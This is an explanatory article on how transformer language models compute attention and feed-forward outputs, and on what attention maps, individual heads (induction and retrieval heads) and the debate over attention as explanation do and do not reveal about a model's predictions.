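# Reading attention maps and feed-forward blocks in transformer language models

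## How a transformer layer combines information from different tokens

A transformer is a neural network that processes a whole sequence at once and lets each position draw on other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and most large language models now build on it. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. They turn each token into a vector of numbers, pass the vectors through a stack of layers, and use the result to compute a probability for every token that could fill a given place, usually the next one. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025).

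A token's *representation* is the vector at its position in a given layer. Before the first layer, the word "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. Each layer then adds some information from other tokens to the representation, a process called *contextualisation*. Within the layer, attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward network then transforms it at each position.

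Attention produces a number for every pair of tokens. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". To judge whether these numbers show which words mattered, one needs to know how the layer computes and uses them.

The formulas below follow the description of Llama, Meta's family of open models, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026). Llama is a reasonable default because its code is often reused for other models. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines Hugging Face's transformers library, a widely used open collection of model code, and reports that, of the 48 language-model designs that joined it in 2025, 39 borrow two or all three of their core blocks from an existing model, with Llama as the most common source. Türkoğlu notes that this share partly reflects how the library's programmers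 write code, so it overstates how similar the designs are. Still, Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by a handful of lines.

### From representations to attention weights

Take the sentence "The nurse put down the cup because it was hot", treat each word as one token, and follow "it", the eighth. Write $x_i$ for the representation at position $i$, a row vector with $d$ coordinates, and $\tilde{x}_i$ for the same vector after normalisation (a rescaling, explained below). An *attention head* is one of several parallel units in a layer, each with its own weights, that copy information between positions. Each head computes three shorter vectors per position:

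$$q_i = \tilde{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = \tilde{x}_i W_K, \qquad v_i = \tilde{x}_i W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query of the receiving position and the key of a source position together determine how much the source counts, and the value carries what the source sends. For "it", the head takes the dot product of $q_8$ with each key, divides by the square root of the query's length in coordinates, $d_h$, and puts the scores through a softmax:

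$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The result $\alpha_{ij}$ is the *attention weight* that the head gives to source token $j$ when it updates position $i$. Weights lie between 0 and 1, and the weights for one receiving position sum to 1. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so a token's weight can rise just because another token's score fell. The division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ is meant to help training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products of long vectors grow so large that the softmax barely responds to small changes, which would leave little signal for the model to learn from.

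An *attention map* is a table of the attention weights for all pairs of positions, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source. Every head in every layer has its own map, so Qwen3-8B, with 32 heads in each of its 36 layers, produces 1,152 maps for a single text.

The type of model determines which cells of the map can be filled. GPT, Llama and Qwen are causal models, in which position $i$ can use only positions up to and including $i$. The software adds minus infinity to the scores of later positions, which makes their weights exactly 0. In the example, "it" cannot use information from "hot", the word from which a human reader can tell that "it" is the cup and not the nurse. A causal model can combine information from "cup" and "hot" only at "hot" or later, so the row for "it" is too early in the sentence to show that step. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of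 the early work on attention maps, is bidirectional. It learned by filling in hidden words, and every position can attend to every other, so "it" can use information from "hot" directly. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) calls causal models autoregressive and bidirectional models masked.

Llama and Qwen encode word order in attention by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. They don't rotate the values. Qwen3 also normalises its queries and keys. Both operations change how much weight each source token gets, but not the value vector it contributes.

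### The attention output as a weighted sum

A head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the results. In the original formulation, the layer then joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the long vector by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to $d$ coordinates. There is a more useful way to write this. Cut $W_O$ into horizontal blocks, one per head, and call the block for head $h$ $W_O^h$. Multiplying the joined vector by the whole matrix gives the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own block and adding:

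$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^{h}\, p_j^{h}, \qquad p_j^{h} = \tilde{x}_j W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

The vector $p_j^h$ is the *projected value vector*, the result of applying head $h$'s value and output matrices to source token $j$'s representation, before the attention weight scales it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rearrangement, which it takes from two 2021 papers.

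The attention output at "it" in one layer of Qwen3-8B is exactly the sum of 256 vectors, one for each combination of the 32 heads and eight visible tokens. The attention weight in each term changes only the length of the projected value vector, not its direction. The projected vector $p_j^h$ does not depend on the receiving token, so within a given head, the vector from "cup" is the same for "because" and "it" but is scaled by different weights. A map of attention weights shows $\alpha$ but not $p$. A small weight on a long vector can add more than a large weight on a short one, and two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel at least partly, even if their weights are large.

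Some models differ slightly from this description. BERT adds a fixed bias vector to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same constant to the output whatever the weights are, so one can treat it as a separate term. Llama 3 and Qwen3 use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Qwen3-8B has eight such pairs of matrices for its 32 heads. The heads in a group have their own queries and, as *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) describes, their own blocks of the output matrix, so their attention weights and projected value vectors still differ.

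Other designs depart further from the formula. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes scaled-down versions of two recent ones, OLMo 3 and Qwen3.5. In OLMo 3, three out of four layers restrict attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, which only sets more of the weights to zero. In Qwen3.5, three out of four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry information forward in a running memory instead of computing a softmax over source tokens, so they have no ordinary attention map.

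### The residual connection and normalisation

The attention output does not replace the old representation. A *residual connection*, a bypass around the component, adds the input back:

$$z_i = x_i + \text{Attn}_i$$

So the representation of "it" reaches $z_8$ both through the bypass, at full size, and through the heads, scaled by the weight they give to position 8 itself. An attention map shows only the weights in the heads and leaves out what the bypass carries.

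*Normalisation* rescales a representation so that its coordinates stay in a workable range. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen use, skips the subtraction and the bias and divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k} v_k^2}}$$

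where $\gamma$ holds the learned factors and $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The divisor depends on the whole vector and therefore on every token that has fed into it. Once a run is over, though, the divisor is a known number. Hold it fixed, and normalisation becomes a linear operation that one can apply to each token's share separately, a point that Ferrando and colleagues credit to earlier work. The resulting split adds up exactly, but it cannot tell how the divisor would have moved had one of the tokens been absent.

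Designs differ in where the normalisation sits. With $f$ for either component:

| Design | One step of the layer | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-norm | $\text{Norm}(x + f(x))$ | original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | $x + f(\text{Norm}(x))$ | GPT-2, Llama, Qwen3 |
| Input and output | $x + \text{Norm}(f(\text{Norm}(x)))$ | Gemma 2 |

Transformer models moved from post-norm to pre-norm for reasons related to training. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that a freshly initialised post-norm model has large gradients near its output, so training has to begin with very small steps. On a German-English translation task, their post-norm model scored about 34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations) with these small initial steps and 8.45 without them. Pre-norm models did not need them. *The Transformer Cookbook*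 (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named the third design and counted Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples, but according to Türkoğlu's reading of the library code, OLMo 2 normalises only the output of each component.

The placement of the normalisation matters a good deal when tracing tokens. In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the main path between the first layer and the last, so the final representation is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components, with one more normalisation before the prediction. In a post-norm model, each normalisation rescales everything accumulated so far, including the bypass. A method developed on BERT (post-norm) therefore needs adjusting before it applies to Llama (pre-norm), even though the components have the same names.

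### The feed-forward network

The *feed-forward network*, also called the MLP, takes the vector at one position, expands it into a longer inner layer, applies a nonlinear function and projects it back. It uses the same weights at every position and never sees two positions together. Its plain form has two matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = g(zW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The original transformer used ReLU for $g$, which sets negative numbers to zero. BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smoother version of ReLU defined as $\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each coordinate of the inner layer is a *hidden unit*, or neuron. A unit computes the dot product of its input weights with the incoming vector, applies $g$, multiplies its row of $W_2$ by the result, and adds that row to the output.

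Llama and Qwen use a gated form, SwiGLU, with three matrices:

$$\text{FFN}(z) = \big(\text{Swish}(zW_{\text{gate}}) \odot zW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

In a SwiGLU layer, the value of each hidden unit is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared this and similar forms with the plain one. He made the inner layer a third smaller to keep the parameter count equal, and still measured slightly better predictions of missing text (a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU). He offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". In mixture-of-experts models, the layer contains many feed-forward networks and uses a few of them for each token. Qwen3's largest model uses eight of 128.

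In a pre-norm model, the network takes the normalised $z_i$ as input. The network, its residual connection and its normalisation together form the *feed-forward block*.

The feed-forward network can change the mixture of tokens that attention produced, even though it works on one position at a time. The vector for "it" reaches the network as a sum of contributions from "nurse", "cup" and the other tokens, and a nonlinear function of a sum is not generally the sum of the function's values. Suppose that two hidden units with ReLU receive $-4$ and $1$ from "nurse", and $1$ and $2$ from "cup". Measured by length, the contribution from "nurse" is about twice as large. The totals are $-3$ and $3$, which ReLU turns into $0$ and $3$. Only the second unit's output remains, and "cup" supplied two thirds of that unit's input. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) made this argument in general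 form in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* and found that feed-forward networks in BERT and GPT-2 shift the mixture.

The example also shows why there is no single correct way to divide the network's output among tokens. "Cup" alone would have switched the first unit on, but "nurse" kept it off, and this influence leaves nothing in the output to count. Gated networks add another difficulty. When each factor in a product is a sum over tokens, multiplying out gives terms that belong to pairs of tokens, such as "nurse" in the gate and "cup" in the other factor. Any method that assigns the output to single tokens needs a rule for dividing these terms. This matters because about two thirds of a layer's parameters are in the feed-forward network in models such as BERT and GPT-2.

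### Three questions about a map

People bring three different questions to a picture of token-to-token influence, and they often answer one with evidence for another.

Where a head "looks" is shorthand for how its attention weights are distributed across tokens, so the attention map shows completely where a head looks. For example, if a head gives "because" a weight of 0.7 when it updates "it", the head is looking mostly at "because".

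How much a token adds to an output vector depends on its attention weight and its projected value vector, and then on the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network. If the projected value vector for "because" is close to zero, the token adds almost nothing even with an attention weight of 0.7. A *contribution map* measures how much each token adds to each output vector, in a table of the same shape as an attention map.

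*What changes the prediction?* The model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the final representation at a position with a learned vector for that token. A large contribution that is perpendicular to all of these vectors has no direct effect on the scores, although a later layer may still use it. To test whether an internal state affects the prediction, researchers carry out an *intervention*, in which they change that state during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and compare the predictions. This is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but it can mislead. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for a change, so that a component that normally matters appears to have no effect. They also warn that crude changes, such as setting a component's output to zero, can push the model into states it never reaches on real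 text.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model computed and *plausible* if it looks right to people. An attention head that links "it" to "cup" gives a plausible account of how a model resolves the pronoun, because a human reader would make the same link. But the account is unfaithful if the model's later output would be the same without that head. A faithful account can also look wrong to people who expect to see grammar, for example when the model relies on a comma or on the first token of the text. Ferrando and colleagues report that researchers have generally considered raw attention weights unfaithful as explanations of what a model does.

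## Reading raw attention weights, and what the patterns of single heads show

A model computes its attention weights every time it processes a text, so a single run is enough to collect every head's attention map. Fast attention code often never builds the whole map, and researchers then have to switch to a slower version that does. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 1,152 maps of Qwen3-8B have more than a billion cells, too many to look through. Researchers have to decide which heads to look at, whether to average them and what to compare them with, and these choices affect what the maps seem to show.

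### Preparing the maps

Models attend between tokens, but most questions about language concern words. BERT splits about 8% of the words in the data used by Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) into several tokens, so *What Does BERT Look At?* converts token weights into word weights. For each split word, it sums the attention weights going to the word's tokens and averages the weights coming from them. The weights from each word still sum to 1 after this conversion.

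Averaging over heads makes the data manageable, but it can produce a pattern that no head has. Suppose one head gives "cup" a weight of 0.9 when updating "it", and another gives "nurse" 0.9. The average shows "it" attending about equally to both, just as it would if each head had split its attention. Averaging also almost erases the pattern of a specialized head. The base version of BERT has 144 heads, so a head that puts all its weight on one token adds only 0.007 to that token's average. The average also doesn't correspond to any step in the computation, because each head multiplies its weights by its own projected value vectors.

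Some recent methods still average across heads. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how fast the model's output score would change with that weight, and then average over all layers and heads. This gives more influence to heads that the output is sensitive to. But they set negative gradients to zero first, so the result leaves out any attention that lowered the score. Averaging also hides which head did what. Averaging one head over many texts is safer, and usually necessary, since a single text can't show what a head does in general.

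The last thing to prepare is a baseline, a rule that ignores the content of the text, such as always picking the previous token. Rules like this are hard to beat because related words often stand next to each other in English. Clark and colleagues found a head that links adjectives to their nouns with 75.6% accuracy, but always picking the next word gets 68.3%.

### Grammar in the heads of BERT

BERT is now an old and small model, and the studies of its heads matter today mostly for their methods. Clark and colleagues collected its attention maps for 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each and found that many heads had very simple patterns. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token on average, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word got more than about 10%.

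In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention went to the separator, a token that marks where a piece of text ends. The separator occurs twice in each passage, so attention spread evenly across all tokens would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to contribute, and they found that changing these weights would barely affect the model's predictions. This was an early observation of what researchers now call attention sinks.

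They then tested whether each head's attention matches grammatical relations, using Wall Street Journal text that linguists had annotated. For each word, they took the other word with the highest weight as the head's prediction. The baseline always predicted the word at a fixed distance, using whichever distance worked best for each relation. The table shows some of the results.

| Relation | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed distance (% correct) |
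| --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner and noun ("the cup") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Verb and direct object ("drank tea") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was seen") | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object ("on the table") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject and verb ("nurses work") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun ("tea cup") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb and particle ("give up") | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

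The head with the highest score in the table, 99.1% on particles, is less remarkable than the one for direct objects, because a particle nearly always comes right after its verb. No single head does well on grammar as a whole.

Each of these scores is the highest among 288 candidates, because Clark and colleagues tried 144 heads in two directions (from the first word to the second and the reverse). They don't describe choosing a head on one set of sentences and scoring it on another, and picking the best of so many candidates inflates its score. If 288 independent heads were each right half the time, the best of them would score about 64% on 100 examples by luck alone, and about 54.5% on 1,000. A lead of 0.2 points, as for nouns that modify nouns, is meaningless here. Luck can't produce the direct-object head's lead of 47 points in a corpus of this size, so that result is real. Anyone who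 repeats the exercise with a few dozen sentences should hold some back for a second test.

One head also did fairly well at coreference, the task of finding which earlier phrase an expression like "she" or "the company" refers to. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Always picking the nearest mention was right 27% of the time, picking the nearest one with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple system of four rules was right 69% of the time. Clark and colleagues cut the documents to 128 tokens, which removed the most distant mentions, so the head might do worse on full documents.

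BERT spreads its grammatical information over many heads. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find the word that each word depends on, using only a weighted combination of the attention weights from all heads. It was right for 61% of words, only slightly better than the 58% for a classifier that used standard word vectors and the distances between words but no attention. Combining the attention weights with the word vectors raised accuracy to 77%.

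### Patterns that position explains

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did a similar study of GPT-2 small, a causal model with 144 heads, using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of the attention went to the first token of the sentence. They excluded this attention from their other measurements, so those measurements describe less than half of the total attention.

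To measure how well a head follows grammar, they computed the share of its remaining attention that connects two grammatically related words. Head 11 in layer 4 (counting from 0) had the highest share, 0.42, but it attends to the previous token whatever that token is. Neighbouring tokens in their corpus have a 42% chance of being grammatically related, so always attending to the previous token would give the same score.

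Vig and Belinkov had a second measure that exposes such cases. Let $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ be a head's average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all sentences $x$. The variability of the head is

$$\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \left|\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Variability is 0 for a head whose map looks the same for every text, and it can't exceed 1. Head 11 in layer 4 had a variability of 0.004, the lowest of all heads. The measure is easy to compute, and computing it makes sense before giving any head a grammatical name.

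Other heads in GPT-2 did respond to content. One gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. Another, head 1 in layer 5, focused on words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart. This pattern resembles that of induction heads, which researchers have since studied in more detail than any other kind of head.

### Induction heads

An *induction head* continues a sequence that has occurred before. If a text contains "The nurse put down the cup. The nurse", the head makes "put" more likely as the next word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out how this happens in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward networks. It takes two heads in different layers:

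1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it. At "put", it copies information about "nurse" into the representation, so that "put" now carries a mark saying that it came after "nurse".
2. A head in the second layer computes its query at the second "nurse" from that word itself, and its keys from the marks. The query matches the key at "put", so "put" gets a high weight.
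3. The value and output matrices of the second head turn "put" into a vector that raises the score of "put" as the next token.

The second head is the induction head. It couldn't do this alone, because an attention score depends only on the representations at the two positions. Without the mark, nothing in the representation of "put" would show which word came before it. This is why one-layer models don't have induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, also saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, where the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the later head attends to the position after it. Llama and Qwen can't use this method because it needs position information in the representations, and they put theirs in the queries and keys.

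Elhage and colleagues used induction heads to show how an attention map can be both informative and misleading. The induction head's map correctly shows that "put" supplied the prediction. But the head attends to "put" because "nurse" came before it, and the first "nurse" may get almost no weight in that row. The first-layer head's map looks trivial, with a line of weights on the previous token, but anyone who dismissed it as a position pattern would miss half of the mechanism.

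The standard test for induction heads uses random tokens, so that ordinary knowledge of which words follow each other can't help. Take a block of $n$ different random tokens and repeat it once. Position $n+k$ then holds the same token as position $k$, and the token that followed it the first time is at position $k+1$. An induction head at position $n+k$ should therefore attend to position $k+1$. With the block "lamp seven of green", the text is "lamp seven of green lamp seven of green". The second "seven" is at position 6, so $k$ is 2 and the head should attend to "of" at position 3. On the map, these cells form a diagonal line $n-1$ positions back from the receiving token. The score of a head is its average weight on the line:

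$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \alpha_{n+k,\,k+1}$$

With $n = 50$, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, while a perfect induction head would score 1. A head that always attended 49 positions back would also score 1, so we need to repeat the test with blocks of different lengths to tell the two apart. Olsson and colleagues used a start-of-text token followed by blocks of 25 tokens, repeated four times.

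A high score shows only that the head attends to the right place. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raise the logit of the token it attends to, which no attention map can show. They measure this by converting the output directly into logits over the vocabulary.

Their larger claim was that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones because it has more text to go on. They followed 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In all the models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. One-layer models had such a period only when the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token. This is good evidence that induction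 matters for the improvement. In small models, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning. They didn't test removal in the large models, where the evidence is mostly correlational, and they pointed out that other combinations of heads might form at the same time and contribute to in-context learning.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on artificial token sequences that they had to learn from context. Setting the outputs of all induction heads to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance. The largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the damage wasn't just from having fewer heads. These models are small by the standards of 2026, and since the largest kept some of its ability,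 the result may not carry over to models with a hundred times as many parameters. In a theoretical study of a simplified transformer, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### Retrieval heads in long texts

*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the heads that find a fact that appeared thousands of tokens earlier. In its test, the model has to repeat a sentence (the needle) from somewhere inside a long, unrelated text. A head passes on a needle token if its highest weight is on that same token in the text when the model produces it. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the needle's tokens on which it passes. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head passes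 on 9 of them, it scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests per model on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, using texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens with the needle at different depths. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly 0. Only 3% to 6% had an average score above 0.1, which they called *retrieval heads*. The threshold is low, since a head can pass it by copying about one needle token in ten. A few heads were much more consistent. In a long-context version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test.

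To find out whether the models depend on these heads, Wu and colleagues switched them off and tested the models on needles they had not used to find the heads. This avoids the selection problem in the BERT study. With the top 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Switching off random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, the accuracy of a Mistral model fell by up to 23.1%. On standard benchmarks, the same model did about as well as before when it answered directly, but worse when it had to write out its reasoning first. Wu and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning depends on retrieving information from the question and the model's own earlier steps.

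The retrieval score does not reliably distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads. Once the model has produced a few words of the needle, an induction head will also attend to the next needle token, because the current token occurred just before it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of head are similar. Only the start of the answer clearly requires more than induction, because the model has not yet produced any needle text to continue.

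Retrieval scores for a base model and its fine-tuned versions correlated above 0.8, so a list of retrieval heads for one should largely hold for the others. The list can't be reused for a different model family, because heads are numbered arbitrarily. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the detection method, as the starting point for improving how models handle long texts.

### What a head's name leaves out

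A name based on the examples where a head's pattern is clearest may not describe what the head does elsewhere. Vig and Belinkov ranked 100,000 sentences by the highest single weight that a head gave in each, and the top sentences often showed a very specific pattern. One head in layer 10 linked acronyms to the phrases they stand for, and another in layer 11 attended from commas to the place names before them. But this kind of ranking selects the sentences that suit a pattern, so it doesn't show what the head does in the rest. Vig and Belinkov reported that most heads "captured multiple types of patterns".

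Accuracy scores can mislead in a similar way. Clark and colleagues report a head that is 86.8% accurate on direct objects, meaning that when a word is a direct object, the head usually attends to its verb. This score doesn't show how often the head does something else. For words that aren't nouns, the same head mostly attends to the separator. To justify naming a head after a relation, one should also randomly sample the cases where it gives a high weight and count how many fit the name.

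Kadem and Zheng (2026), in their review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses and then removing heads to test them. A head's name allows a stricter test than removal, because it implies what the head's attention weights should be. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models, he replaced an induction head's attention weights with idealised ones that attended to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token, or to the first token if there were none. With these weights, the model avoided about 65% of the increase in prediction error caused by removing the head. Letting the head match two preceding tokens as well as one raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect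 unexplained.

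## Does a high attention weight mean that the token mattered?

Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and its attention map shows a high weight on the word "waste". In 2019, researchers began to debate in print whether a high weight like this means that the model reached its decision because of that word. Most of them say a token matters if the prediction would have been different without it.

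Most of the experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and which transformers have since replaced. These networks had one attention layer with one head, so each text had a single set of weights. This makes them the easiest case for inferring a token's importance from its attention weight.

### How weight and effect can differ

The typical network in this dispute has three parts. An encoder reads the text in both directions and produces a vector $h_j$ for each word, which also carries information from the words around it. The attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_j$ and adds up the weighted vectors. A linear classifier turns the sum into a score $s$, and a sigmoid function turns the score into a probability. With $\theta$ for the classifier's learned vector, the score is a weighted average:

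$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j u_j, \qquad u_j = \theta \cdot h_j$$

Here $u_j$ is the score that the text would get if all the attention went to word $j$. To test word $i$, set its weight to zero and scale up the others so that they sum to 1 again. The score then changes by

$$s - s_{\text{without } i} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(u_i - s)$$

A high weight makes the first factor large, but the effect also depends on how far $u_i$ is from the average. If $u_i$ equals the average, removing the word changes nothing, whatever its weight.

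In the review "The plot is dull but the acting is superb", "superb" might have a weight of 0.5 and a $u$ of 4, and "dull" a weight of 0.4 and a $u$ of −2, while the other words share the remaining 0.1 with a $u$ of 0. The score is 1.2, so the model calls the review positive. Without "superb", the score falls to −1.6 and the decision changes. Without "dull", it rises to 3.3. Both words stand out on a heatmap of the weights, although "dull" counts against the decision. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show the direction of an effect. This *sign problem* remains even when the weights correctly pick out the words with the largest effects.

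### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights behave as an explanation should. They trained recurrent networks on seven classification tasks, such as judging film reviews and detecting diabetes in hospital notes. They also trained networks to answer two sets of questions about short texts and to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The numbers here come from the first version of the paper, which they later revised.

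They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of importance. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in the output after deleting the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.36 means that the measures agree on 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows average values for some of the tasks. Where it gives a range, the range covers the two classes that the model could predict.

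| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.48–0.50 | 0.47–0.49 |
| Diabetes, from hospital notes | 0.31–0.36 | 0.24–0.29 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.34–0.36 | 0.30–0.33 |
| Hockey or baseball, from newsgroup posts | 0.11–0.18 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.19 | 0.15 |

They then changed the weights without changing the rest of the network. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words typically moved this probability by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also searched for the set of weights that differed most from the original while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for the question tasks). With the set they found for this review, the model attended to "was"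 instead of "waste" and made the same prediction. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so a heatmap that highlights "waste" is misleading.

Jain and Wallace measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. The search often found weights with a divergence close to 0.69. It mostly failed when the model predicted diabetes. They think that a few words, such as "diabetic", determine those predictions, so moving attention away from them changes the output.

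The formula above may explain why shuffling often has so little effect. If the encoder makes the vectors in a text similar, every $u_j$ is close to $s$, and it hardly matters how the model distributes its attention. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites work that found very similar vectors in such networks. The limit of 0.01 also allows large changes in the score when a prediction is confident. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6, and the search could raise this to −3.9 or lower it by any amount. The attention weights behind a confident prediction can therefore change a lot without exceeding the limit.

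### Removing the items with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only the weaker claim that attention weights show which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter. They left open how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and reran only the classifier. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible answers.

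In one test, researchers removed either the item with the highest weight or another one chosen at random. For models that attend to whole sentences, removing only the top item changed the decision in about 8% to 12% of documents where removing the random item did not. The reverse was true in about 1% to 3%. The weights are therefore clearly better than chance at identifying items that affect the decision. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. For example, several sentences in a question about sport can each be enough to identify the topic.

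They also removed items one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the decision changed. A good ranking of importance should change the decision after few removals. They then ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, which reflects what each vector would add to the decision, not how much weight the vector gets. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better still. With any of these rankings, a large share of the text often had to be removed before models that attend to single words changed their decision, and an explanation that lists hundreds of words is of little use.

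The encoder made a large difference. In models whose encoders mixed each word only with its close neighbours, decisions changed after fewer removals. In models with no encoder, removing a small fraction of the items was often enough to change the decision, and attention weights ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few important words over many positions. The weight on the position of "waste" then applies to a vector that also contains much information from other words, while other vectors contain some of the information from "waste".

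### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, and nobody had shown that a network could learn to produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be correct without being the only one. A film review in the data has 179 words on average, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many different sets of weights are bound to give the same result.

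The second argument is weaker if the goal is a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that if a model can give the same prediction with very different attention weights, the weights don't show how it gets from input to output. Their tests are more useful than this argument because other researchers can apply them to their own models.

They first checked whether the network needed attention at all. They trained a version that gives every word the same weight and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. On two news datasets, the uniform version scored less than 0.01 lower. They dropped these datasets because learned attention weights can't explain much if the model does equally well with uniform ones.

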